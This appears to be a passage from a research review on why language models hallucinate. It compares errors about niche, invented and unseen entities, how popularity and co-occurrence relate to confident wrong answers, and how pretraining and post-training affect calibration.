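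The hypothesis combines two ideas that lead to different predictions. If recognising a title suppresses a default refusal, as it seems to in Claude 3.5 Haiku, models should answer all five questions about a niche paper roughly equally often. If models guess because a guess might be right, they should give a year of publication, which they have a fair chance of guessing, more often than a DOI, which they have almost no chance of guessing. Results for each question template would help distinguish the two ideas, but Fan and colleagues did not publish them.

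With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often, especially on niche items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. Fan and colleagues suspect that effective reasoning helps a model detect the limits of its knowledge. If so, part of the gap between niche and fabricated items comes from answering with too little reasoning, and a model could close that part without learning more facts.

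The sample is small, with 50 questions in each category. At an error rate near 50%, the difference between two categories has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a gap for one model in one subject would have to be about 20 points to stand out clearly from chance. Testing more models on the same titles does not help if the titles are unusual.

The two sets are also less closely matched than one would expect from the templates. One published question is about the dimensions of "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, a real artist, and another is about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by the invented Aisha K. Belmonte. Neither question follows the published templates, and each names the artist. A model could have learned something about Karmakar but nothing about the painting, so his name may have prompted an answer that the title alone would not. The template about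 museum departments also poorly fits a new work in a local gallery, which might not belong to any museum.

The style of the titles is harder to rule out as an explanation. "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" sounds more like an invented title than "Surface 6" does. If models decline questions about fabricated items because the titles sound made up, the gap between niche and fabricated items would appear even if the niche items were absent from the training text.

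### Invented concepts in PhantomBench

*PhantomBench* is a much larger test, with more than 60,000 invented concepts and 21 models. The researchers made new terms by replacing half the words in real medical, scientific and legal terms, sometimes with a blend of two words, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For entities, they combined common patterns from the names of real events, works and places with rarer words, as in "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no exact match in Dolma in any of four capitalization styles.

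They then asked whether each thing exists, what it is or means, when it began or happened, and where. The last three questions presuppose that the thing exists. The six models that answered the full set had average error rates of 16% for questions about existence, 22% for dates, 29% for places and 33% for meanings. The effect of the question varied in a sample of 1,200 invented entities that the researchers gave to more models.

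| Error per question on invented entities | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

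GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, seldom affirms that an invented entity exists, but it answers four in five questions about where the entity is or took place. Since any such answer is an error, its error rate on half-known entities can be at most a quarter higher. Llama 3.1 8B answers only 4% of these questions about invented entities, so its error rate on half-known ones could be much higher.

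Asking a question that presupposes an entity exists does not always lead a model to answer. Llama 3.1 8B made fewer errors when asked for dates than when asked whether an entity exists, perhaps because a wrong "yes" is easier to produce than a specific wrong date. Larger models are not reliably better at declining to answer. In the table, the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen answer more questions about invented entities than the smaller models in their families do, on all four types of question.

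These rates leave out some false statements. The researchers read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 included false information. The rates also probably count some reasonable readings of the words as errors about meaning, since anyone can work out roughly what a two-word medical term would mean if it existed. Questions about dates and places are closer to the factual questions that researchers ask about real entities.

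### What the correlation with rare concepts means

The researchers also tested real concepts, which they classed as rare if they had at most 15 matches in Dolma and common if they had at least 500. They compared abstention rates in 64 settings, one for each combination of eight models, four question types, and two kinds of concept (terms and entities). Across these settings, the abstention rate for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts and at 0.322 with the rate for common ones. The researchers conclude that invented concepts can serve as a proxy for rare ones.

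This correlation is compatible with HalluHard, where models treated obscure real items and fabricated ones differently, because a correlation shows only whether two sets of rates rise and fall together. If three models abstained on 90%, 60% and 30% of questions about invented concepts, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of questions about rare ones, the correlation would be 1. Yet the first model would attempt an answer four times as often for rare concepts as for invented ones. The claim about half-known entities predicts this kind of difference.

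Much of the correlation could come from general differences in how readily models abstain, because a model that abstains often will do so for both kinds of concept. The correlation with common concepts may be lower partly because many of the models seldom abstain on them. Their rates therefore vary little, which tends to weaken a correlation.

The researchers published only the correlation, not the abstention rates for rare concepts, so it is unclear whether models abstain equally often on rare and invented concepts. If they do, that would count against the claim, at least for concepts this rare. A model gets some answers about real concepts right and none about invented ones, so with equal abstention it would make fewer errors about the rare concepts.

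There is some evidence that the models did treat rare concepts as unfamiliar. The researchers sorted abstentions by type, such as admitting ignorance, suggesting that the name is a typo, or asking for context. For most models, the mix of types was similar for invented and rare concepts. For common concepts, in a larger share of abstentions, the model accepted that the concept existed and declined only the particular question, for instance by replying that the concept has no date.

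Fifteen matches in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens is very few, so many of the rare concepts may appear too rarely for a model to recognise their names. In that case they belong with the unseen entities, and the moderately familiar ones are among the concepts with 16 to 499 matches, which the comparison left out. HalluHard's niche papers could well appear more often in training text than *PhantomBench*'s rare concepts. A paper with 40 citations has its title in 40 reference lists, as well as on the publisher's page and in indexes, though some of these may be missing from a model's training text. The two results would then be compatible, with abstention staying high up to a dozen or so mentions and falling after that, but neither study tested this.

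The counts are also only approximate for seven of the eight models. Only OLMo-7B was trained on this version of Dolma, so a concept with 15 matches there may have appeared far more often, or not at all, in the other models' training data.

### Invented bookstores and invented species

The benchmark by Bang and colleagues covers both real and invented entities, so errors about the two can be compared in the same 13 models. Alongside their Wikipedia questions, they built a task called NonExistentRefusal with two kinds of invented names. They had language models make up businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and kept only names that a web search did not find. They also recombined words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make new ones, such as the species name "Penapis lusitanica". They asked each model to describe the invented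 entities and counted a reply as an error if it treated the entity as real.

| Error per question | Real Wikipedia topics | Names thought up by language models | Recombined species and medicine names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 19% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 24% | 13% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 15% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12% | 2% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% | 11% | 48% |
| Mistral Nemo | 75% | 76% | 91% |

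Eleven of the 13 models made more errors per question about real topics than about names invented by language models. Only three made more errors about real topics than about the recombined names, and for one of these, Llama 3.1 405B, the difference was negligible. Whether models appear to make more errors about real entities than about invented ones therefore depends largely on how the researcher invents the names. The comparison is rough, because the Wikipedia questions cover topics of every level of popularity and ask for single facts, while the questions about invented names ask for a description.

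Models probably make more errors on recombined names because the parts are familiar. A species name follows a fixed pattern, and the second word often indicates a place or a feature, so a model can produce a plausible description without having seen the name. For example, a Claude model described the invented "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could confidently provide. Bang and colleagues note that Claude models often hedged in this way. They count such replies as errors, though the errors may not be confident ones.

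Acceptance rates also varied by subject. GPT-4o accepted 22% of the invented medicines, 68% of the animals, 82% of the plants and 91% of the bacteria. Both Gemma 2 models accepted none of the medicines, because they refuse to give information about any medicine, real or invented. An average across subjects therefore reflects both caution about medical advice and how models respond to unfamiliar names.

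Models also detect some invented entities by their style. Bang and colleagues found that models often identified names they had generated themselves as nonexistent. The researchers reduced this effect by having two models propose names and a third combine them, rotating the roles among the models. Fan and colleagues do not describe how they made their fabricated titles, so a similar effect could have contributed to the gap they reported.

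In one part of the task, Bang and colleagues varied familiarity by placing invented businesses and events in cities and countries that appear rarely, moderately often or very often in Google's collection of digitised books. Models accepted the invented entities most often in places that appear moderately often. The main text evidently mislabels this group's rate as the lowest, since the appendix gives it as the highest and the explanation in both places requires it to be the highest.

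According to that explanation, models recognise that they know little about a rarely mentioned place, and they know enough about a famous one to tell that the business or event does not exist. The claim about famous places is less convincing for businesses than for events, since even a model that knows Paris well can't have learned every café there. Still, every answer in this setting is wrong, so the peak at moderate familiarity must come from how readily the models answer. Bang and colleagues show the size of the peak only in a graph, and it reflects familiarity with the place, not with the business or event in the question.

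### Invented entities as stand-ins for unseen ones

A model has had no chance to learn facts about an invented entity or about a real one that its training text never mentions. But the two can still produce different error rates. For example, the reply that a paper does not exist is correct if the paper is invented but an error, perhaps a confident one, if the paper is real. Tests with invented entities count such denials as successes, so they can understate errors about real entities that the model has never seen.

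Guessing can lead models to make fewer errors about unseen real entities than about invented ones, even when they attempt the same share of questions. A model may correctly guess a fact about a real entity from its name alone, as with PopQA's questions about countries, but any guess about an invented entity is wrong.

Invented and real names may also differ in how familiar they seem. *PhantomBench* reports that Gemma 3 12B, when asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", described a disaster in North Tarrytown, New York. The full name has no match in Dolma, but any model is familiar with the airline and the type of accident. Many real entities that a model has never seen also have names made of ordinary words, so this is a problem for the comparison only if invented names contain more or fewer such words than real names do.

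Human ratings suggest that *PhantomBench*'s invented entities are imperfectly matched to rare real ones. Two fluent English speakers rated the invented entities as less specific, at 2.6 out of 5 on average compared with 3.6 for the real ones, a statistically significant difference. A model may respond to a vague name by asking for context, which counts as an abstention, when it would have answered if the name were more specific. The invented entities were also rated less plausible, at 3.7 compared with 4.3. That difference was not statistically significant, but it could still be genuine, since the comparison included only 12 real entities.

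A name missing from one collection of text may still have been in a model's training data. Dolma stops in 2023, and most of the models were trained on other collections, some of them later. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) uses a closer control. It replaces known names with names that look similar but that, according to an Infini-gram search, do not appear in the model's training data. This makes it less likely that a difference in the model's behaviour comes from the form of the name.

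The other option is to use real things that are newer than the model's training text, like the 283 songs that Ferrando and colleagues tested. A paper published a month after the training cutoff has an ordinary title, but the model can't have seen it unless a draft was already online. HalluHard's templates would work for such papers. If models declined questions about new papers as often as questions about fabricated ones, the extra errors about niche papers would probably come from exposure. If models answered them as readily as questions about niche papers, the fabricated titles were probably too easy to spot.

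## Which wrong answers models give and how confident they are in them

Most of the comparisons between popularity bands, and between real and invented entities, count wrong answers without recording the model's confidence, so they don't show whether the extra errors about familiar names are confident ones. Confidence may depend as much on the answer as on the entity in the question. A model that can't recall who directed a film might name a famous director with no link to it, or the film's producer, whose name often appears beside the title.

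### Famous answers and associated answers

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured both possibilities. They asked ChatGPT and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters who directed each of 10,964 films, who performed each of 2,157 songs, and in which city each of 13,309 basketball players was born. They measured the popularity of the entity in the question and of the answer by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover each, and the association between the two by co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

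| ChatGPT's wrong answers (medians) | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the entity in the question | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| Popularity of the correct answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Popularity of the answer given | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Co-occurrence of entity and correct answer | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Co-occurrence of entity and answer given | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct answer or more strongly associated with the entity. ChatGPT's errors on basketball players fit the popularity explanation well. It kept naming the same large cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, compared with about 80% for films and songs. Badhe and colleagues expect models to fall back on common answers in this way when facts are rare.

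ChatGPT's errors on films show the opposite pattern: the median wrong director was much less popular than the median correct one. But ChatGPT answered 94% of the film questions correctly, so these errors are few and perhaps unusual. In the five open models, the wrong director was more popular than the right one in 48% to 64% of errors. A name drawn at random from the other correct answers would be more popular about half the time, so the tendency to name famous directors is weak in some of these models.

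The second part of the conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. In the open models, only 5% to 10% of wrong answers about films and 9% to 16% about songs co-occurred with the entity more often than the correct answer did. The typical wrong director appeared with the film in at most one Wikipedia article. The share was higher for basketball players, at 33% to 47%, but players and cities co-occur so rarely that a single article can change the result.

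### What confidence rises with

Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(g_i \mid g_1, \ldots, g_{i-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th token. Averaging the probabilities gives higher values than multiplying them. If the three tokens of a name have probabilities of 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, their product is 0.28 but their average is 0.74. The low first probability reflects uncertainty about which person to name, but once the model has produced that token, the rest of a familiar name is easy to predict. The average may therefore overstate confidence, especially in famous names.

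The researchers then tested which measures rise with this confidence. They converted every quantity to ranks and calculated partial correlations, which relate confidence to one measure after removing what the other two predict. A value of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no overall tendency to rise or fall together. The table gives the range across models for wrong answers only. The basketball column covers three models because the other three answered too few basketball questions correctly.

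| Partial correlation with confidence, wrong answers only | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence of entity and answer given | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Popularity of the answer given | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Popularity of the entity in the question | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

For songs, co-occurrence predicted confidence better than either kind of popularity in all six models. For films, it did so in Llama 3 and ChatGPT, but in the four Qwen models the answer's popularity predicted confidence slightly better. For basketball players, co-occurrence made almost no difference, probably because the counts vary so little.

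The two highest correlations, 0.50 and 0.66, are both for ChatGPT and may be inflated. The researchers marked a reply as correct only if it contained the listed answer, so a correct name in another form would count as an error. Such replies would tend to have both high confidence and high co-occurrence, and they would make up a larger share of the counted errors for a model that makes few real ones.

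The popularity of the entity in the question was almost unrelated to confidence for films and songs, and weakly related for basketball players. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that recognising a name makes a model more confident in any answer it gives. It is compatible with another version, that exposure to an entity leads the model to associate wrong answers with it.

Partial correlations cannot rule out that second version, because they remove any effect that works through co-occurrence. A film that many articles mention appears alongside more people, so the model has more associated names to choose from. If that makes it more confident, the effect is attributed to co-occurrence in the table. Figures from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* suggest that this happens. Errors that drew on a learned association made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular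 subjects and 29% on the most popular.

If a model's confidence comes from association, the kind of question should matter as much as how famous the entity is. Match reports mention a little-known footballer alongside many clubs and team-mates, but few towns. A model would then be more confident in a wrong answer about which club he once played for than in one about where he was born.

### Why a rank correlation cannot find a peak

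As with the medical codes that Born and colleagues studied, a correlation near zero can hide a rise and a fall that cancel out. Suppose a model gives wrong answers about five films, ordered from most obscure to most famous, with confidence of 60%, 75%, 90%, 75% and 60%. Confidence peaks in the middle, but the rank correlation between popularity and confidence is zero.

The weak positive correlation for basketball players is similarly ambiguous. Confidence could rise slightly over the whole range of popularity, or it could rise steeply among obscure players and fall by a smaller amount among famous ones. Average confidence for each popularity band would distinguish these cases, but Ni and colleagues published only the correlations. Their questions come from Wikidata, so they also lack a group of unseen entities from which to measure a rise.

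### How confident the errors were

Models were confident in most of their errors, whatever the subject, as measured by average probability. Average confidence in wrong answers was 0.78 for both films and songs, and 0.74 for basketball players. Association helps explain why a model is more confident in one wrong answer than another, but not why confidence is high overall, since the wrong cities hardly co-occur with the players.

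The same models appear less confident in their wrong answers by other measures. When the researchers sampled more answers to each question, average agreement in meaning was only 0.32 for wrong answers. When they asked models whether they could answer correctly, the average score was 0.49 for questions the models got wrong. A model may therefore not repeat a wrong answer to which it assigned high token probabilities. The partial correlations used only token probabilities, so they do not show whether association also makes wrong answers more consistent.

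The calibration gap was widest where models were least accurate. For ChatGPT it was 4 percentage points on films, 23 on songs and 44 on basketball players. The films are more popular than the songs and players, so this is consistent with the rival view that overconfidence is worst for obscure entities. But the questions in the three sets cover different kinds of fact, and birthplaces may be harder to learn than directors even for equally famous entities.

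A strong association also more often indicates a correct answer than a wrong one. Using co-occurrence alone, Ni and colleagues correctly sorted right answers from wrong ones 88% of the time for films, compared with 82% using the model's confidence. The figures were 87% and 81% for songs, but 62% and 69% for basketball players. Even among the quarter of film answers in which the open models were most confident, correct directors appeared with the film in an average of 16 more articles than wrong ones.

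So it is reasonable for a model to be more confident in an associated answer. Confident errors would become more common as association strengthened only if confidence in the remaining wrong answers rose faster than the number of wrong answers fell. Ni and colleagues measured both tendencies but did not combine them into a rate of confident errors.

Their results also conflict on whether models make more errors about more popular entities when exposure to the fact is similar. They grouped questions by how often the entity and the correct answer co-occurred, and found that within these groups models were more accurate when the ratio of co-occurrence to the entity's popularity was higher. This suggests that facts about more popular entities are harder to recall at similar exposure. For films, however, accuracy correlated positively with popularity when co-occurrence was held constant, with partial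 correlations of 0.09 to 0.32. The groups may have been so wide that questions with a higher ratio also had higher co-occurrence.

### The same pattern in newer models

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found a similar relationship on SimpleQA with four newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the entities in the question and those in the answer by the number that mention either. The models' stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the share of the ten replies that agreed both rose with this overlap.

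This adds two measures of confidence that Ni and colleagues did not relate to association. It is weaker evidence about errors, because the averages appear to cover all answers in each group. Answers with more overlap are more often correct, so part of the rise in confidence would then be justified. Wang and colleagues also found that every method they tried for spotting errors worked less well as overlap rose, which suggests that wrong answers with strong associations look more like right ones.

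Wang and colleagues' measure also divides the number of articles two entities share by the number that mention either one. If a little-known scientist and a university share 10 of 20 such articles, the overlap is 0.5. If a celebrity and a university share 10 of 1,000, it is 0.01. More exposure therefore does not necessarily mean a stronger association with any one answer. An entity that appears in few articles, always beside the same wrong name, can be very strongly associated with that name. Such an entity may be close to moderately familiar, but Wang and colleagues did not report confidence by the entity's popularity.

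### Frequent and infrequent entities

An older comparison, *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), controls the wording of the question more tightly. It contains 283,455 pairs of multiple-choice questions, with the same question applied to a frequent and an infrequent entity of the same kind, such as two universities. The two groups come from the head and the tail of DBpedia, using the same cutoffs as Sun and colleagues.

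Every model was less accurate and less certain about the infrequent entities. For GPT-4o without example questions, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 85.8% and stated uncertainty rose from 14.2 to 31.0. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 73.9%, but uncertainty rose only from 13.5 to 18.3.

If these scores run from 0 to 100, GPT-4o was underconfident about both groups, by about 8 points for frequent entities and 17 for infrequent ones. GPT-4o-mini was almost perfectly calibrated on frequent entities and about 8 points overconfident on infrequent ones. The two models' confidence fell at very different rates as entities became more obscure.

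The results for open models are harder to interpret because Zong and colleagues measured uncertainty by perplexity. In a related test, they calculated perplexity over the question and answer together. If they did the same in the main comparison, an unusual name would raise the perplexity even when the model was sure of its answer. Adding example questions to the prompt almost removed the difference, which fits this explanation. For Llama 3 8B, perplexity rose from 54 to 82 without examples, but only from 22 to 24 with them.

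Zong and colleagues also retested questions that the model had answered correctly but with low certainty, or incorrectly but with high certainty. They turned each of the four options into a statement and gave credit only if the model judged all four correctly. With example questions in the prompt, GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by 14 points on frequent entities and by 31 on infrequent ones, so many of its correct answers about infrequent entities failed this stricter test.

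This comparison doesn't test the claim that models make more confident errors about half-known entities than about unseen ones, because it has no middle band of familiarity and doesn't average confidence separately for wrong answers. It does count against a steady rise in overall confidence as entities become more obscure. For the claim to hold, confidence in wrong answers must fall at the obscure end.

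### Popular options in multiple-choice questions

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, an August 2026 study, appears to show a much larger effect. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues tested 22 open models on 12,210 four-option questions. They measured each option's popularity by Wikipedia page views, rescaled within each question so that the most popular option scored 1.0. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, which is at least 25% with four options.

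Models' confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 regardless of how popular the chosen option was, but their accuracy fell from 0.45 when the option's popularity score was 0.3 or lower to 0.03 when it was above 0.7. Taken at face value, this means models are nearly always wrong when they choose a popular option, yet about as confident as when they choose an obscure one.

The design of the questions produces most of this fall. The detailed figures come from a version in which all three wrong options are more popular than the correct one, so the correct option can score above 0.7 only if all four options do. In an invented example, the wrong options score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 and the correct option scores 0.1. Someone guessing blindly would be 25% confident in every choice, but their accuracy would be 100% when they chose an option scoring below 0.3 and zero when they chose one above 0.7.

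When models chose an option with a low score, their accuracy was 46%, compared with 57% for middle scores and 3.5% for high scores. The calibration gaps were 6, 1 and 49 points respectively, so overconfidence was lowest in the middle group. However, the scores describe the answer chosen, not the entity in the question.

A fairer test is whether models get more questions wrong when the wrong options become more popular. Abdallah and colleagues used several versions of each question, all with the same correct answer.

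| Version of the questions | Average accuracy of the 22 open models |
|---|---|
| Wrong options chosen at random | 42.5% |
| Wrong options all more popular than the correct one | 43.8% |
| Wrong options all less popular than the correct one | 43.3% |

Popular wrong options did not make the open models less accurate. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to eliminate because they have little to do with the question. The last row is less informative than it looks because the researchers reused the random version whenever they lacked enough less popular options. This probably happened often, since most of the correct answers were already obscure.

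Commercial models did score lower when the wrong options were popular. On the 874 questions from one source, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% with random wrong options to 58.7% with popular ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. Each fall is about three times its standard error. Popular wrong answers can therefore mislead stronger models, but by 6 or 7 points, far less than the fall from 45% to 3% suggests.

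Two further results in the study also partly follow from its design. In a separate test on questions that the models had answered correctly without options, 99.8% of their errors were choices more popular than the correct answer, but every wrong option in that test was chosen to be more popular. Abdallah and colleagues also report that 29% of the errors in the popular version were on questions that the same model answered correctly when the wrong options were less popular, and about 27% were on questions that it answered correctly with random wrong options. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, a similar number of questions must have gone from wrong to right when the wrong options were popular.

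Models were not generally more confident when they chose popular options. On the largest set of questions, in the version with popular wrong answers, 21 of the 22 models were less confident when they chose a more popular option. Since the correct option was the least popular, this probably means only that models were surer when they were right. In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite wrongly chose Marguerite of Valois over Marie de' Medici with a probability of 27.6%, barely above a blind guess.

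### Changing associations in the training text

All of these results are correlations or depend on the choice of options. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, changed what models read. They start from a simple model of how a language model chooses between two answers when it knows the relevant facts about both:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid q)}{P(\text{right} \mid q)} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{wrong}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}} \times \frac{P(q \mid \text{wrong})}{P(q \mid \text{right})}$$

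Here π is how common the associations behind each answer are in the training text, and *P*(*q* | answer) is how strongly the wording of the question *q* is linked to those associations. A model can give a wrong answer because the associations behind it are common, because the wording is strongly linked to them, or both. These resemble the two influences Ni and colleagues measured as the popularity of the answer and its co-occurrence with the entity.

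In an example from Tong and colleagues, a model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not play with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, but he did play with the All-Stars, so the correct answer is Stewart. Both men recorded for the label, and Tong and colleagues suggest that the training text links it more strongly to Clapton.

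To test whether such links cause errors, they invented 100 people in 50 pairs and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. In the most unequal condition, 28 sentences linked one person in a pair to one institution, 2 linked that person to a second institution, and the rest stated a neutral fact. They swapped the institutions for the other person. In the equal condition, each person had 2 sentences about each institution. They further trained three open models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on these sentences, changing only the last four layers and a final scaling step.

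They then gave each model short biographies of both people and asked which one matched a description. The description mentioned an institution that both biographies listed, so the institution favored neither person. Other facts in the biographies determined the correct answer. They compared the average log-probability per token of the two names and calculated how much the model's preference shifted when they replaced one institution with the other.

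| Shift in preference per token | Equal exposure | Most unequal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The shift grew with the inequality in all three models and all nine training runs. At the most unequal setting, changing the institution multiplied the wrong name's relative probability per token by about 1.8 in Ministral, 1.3 in Qwen and 1.07 in Llama. The researchers started from the same model each time and changed only the mix of sentences, so this is good causal evidence that training associations can shift a model towards a wrong answer, even when the prompt contains the facts needed for the right one.

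Every person had 40 sentences in every condition, so exposure to each person stayed constant while one association grew. The experiment therefore supports association as a cause, but it does not test whether more exposure to a name makes errors more confident. It also measured which of two names in the prompt the model preferred, whereas a model answering freely would have to produce a name itself and could decline to answer.

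In real questions, strong associations were as common behind right answers as behind wrong ones. Tong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,066 questions about pairs of scientists, using only questions for which the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked separately. Blanking out a key phrase, such as the name of an award, shifted the model's preference by 0.45 when it had answered wrongly and by 0.50 when it had answered correctly. Blanking out an unrelated phrase of the same length had almost no effect. A strong association can support either the right or the wrong answer, so its strength alone does not reveal an error.

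In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, newer commercial models often chose the wrong scientist even though they correctly answered separate questions about the facts that determined the right answer. These errors concern entities fairly familiar to the models. Confident errors therefore do not have to come from missing facts, which makes it harder to attribute every error about a familiar name to partial knowledge.

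*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) adds evidence from models trained from scratch on artificial text. When a common fact and a rare one shared part of their wording, models tended to complete the rare one with the common fact's answer. The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of how many times more common the first fact was, so each doubling of that ratio added about the same amount to the error rate. Larger models made more of these errors, although they usually recall more facts.

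### Associations with names the model has never seen

An association can also make a model answer a question about a person who was not in its training text. Wang and colleagues invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They also trained the models to reply "I don't know" to questions about people outside the training text.

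As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about new people whose names came from the same lists. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million. These people were absent from the training data, but their surnames appeared in it often. An informative surname can therefore lead a model to give a confident wrong answer about an unseen person, although under the claim such errors should occur mainly with moderately familiar entities.

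Wang and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which confidence remains high for unseen cases wherever an association is strong. In their set-up, the association gives the right answer 99% of the time, so a confidence close to 99% is justified. The other 1% are confident errors, and no confidence threshold can remove them without also removing correct answers. Such a model can make confident errors without being overconfident on average.

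Clues in an entity's name lead models to make more confident errors about unseen entities. How many more depends partly on how well post-training teaches a model to decline when it has only such a clue. For the claim to be right, models must make confident errors about moderately familiar entities at a higher rate than about unseen ones, even with the errors these clues add.

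## How post-training changes confidence in obscure and well-known facts

Post-training can change how often a model answers and how confident it is in its answers, which are two of the three factors that determine the rate of confident errors. Base models, which have not been post-trained, rarely decline to answer, but their confidence usually matches their accuracy.

### Why a base model is roughly calibrated

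Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured a model's confidence by how much its answers to the same question agreed. They gave each model five example questions, asked every test question 50 times with some randomness, and grouped replies with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence.

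Their explanation starts from the loss that pretraining minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. If we count only whether the top answer is right, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the top answer's probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so the model could improve without learning any new facts.

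Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. The rest of the explanation relies on the assumption, supported by partial proofs, that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn. They argue that an adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing the first word, how its answers will be distributed. Kalai and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that the miscalibration term in their bound on hallucinations is small after pretraining.

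The tests covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, and used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under 1 billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A model can therefore get most questions about obscure facts wrong and still have suitably low confidence in its answers.

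Calibration failed in two situations the theory had singled out. Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first, because a model often can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. Many post-trained models were also miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version trained only to imitate example replies stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version that also had preference training did not. Preference training makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration on questions unlike the training text, such as questions built around popular misconceptions.

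### What this implies for names the model has never met

A model can be well calibrated over a whole set of questions but poorly calibrated on the obscure ones. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer. It is right on 85% of the 900 questions about entities in its training data and on 35% of the 100 questions about unseen entities. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but it is overconfident by 45 percentage points on the unseen entities.

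Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theory to separate groups of questions, predicting that a base model should be calibrated on each group if it can also tell which group a question belongs to. For unseen entities, the model has to recognise that a name is new. Ferrando and colleagues found internal features in the base version of Gemma 2 that separate known from unknown names, so this condition is at least plausible. Ordinary training text also provides practice, because it keeps introducing new names, and a confident guess about an unfamiliar person usually increases the loss.

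Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the opposite in models trained on artificial biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. Most of the models were small, with about 44 million parameters. They learned in three phases. In the first, they learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. In the second, they stopped improving for a period almost proportional to the number of people. During this plateau, they predicted about as well as a model with only the overall frequencies and no information about individuals, which is the appropriate basis for predictions about a person who wasn't in the training data.

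In the third phase, the models began to learn facts about individuals and immediately became overconfident about people absent from the training text. A model that has learned to recall a person's attributes apparently produces a definite answer for any name. This supports the rival view that models make confident errors about unseen entities, at least when they have not been trained to decline.

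The design may exaggerate the effect. The training biographies describe a fixed set of people, so the model eventually has seen every name before, and nothing in training penalises confidence about unseen people, whereas real text does. The main experiments also included no moderately familiar people, because each person appeared equally often. When Zucchet and colleagues made some people much more common than others, as in real text, the plateau became shorter. Overconfidence about unseen people would then presumably start earlier, when the model had still learned little about most people.

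### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed mark every reply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so training a model to score well on them teaches it to guess. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rate an admission of ignorance below an answer containing mistakes.

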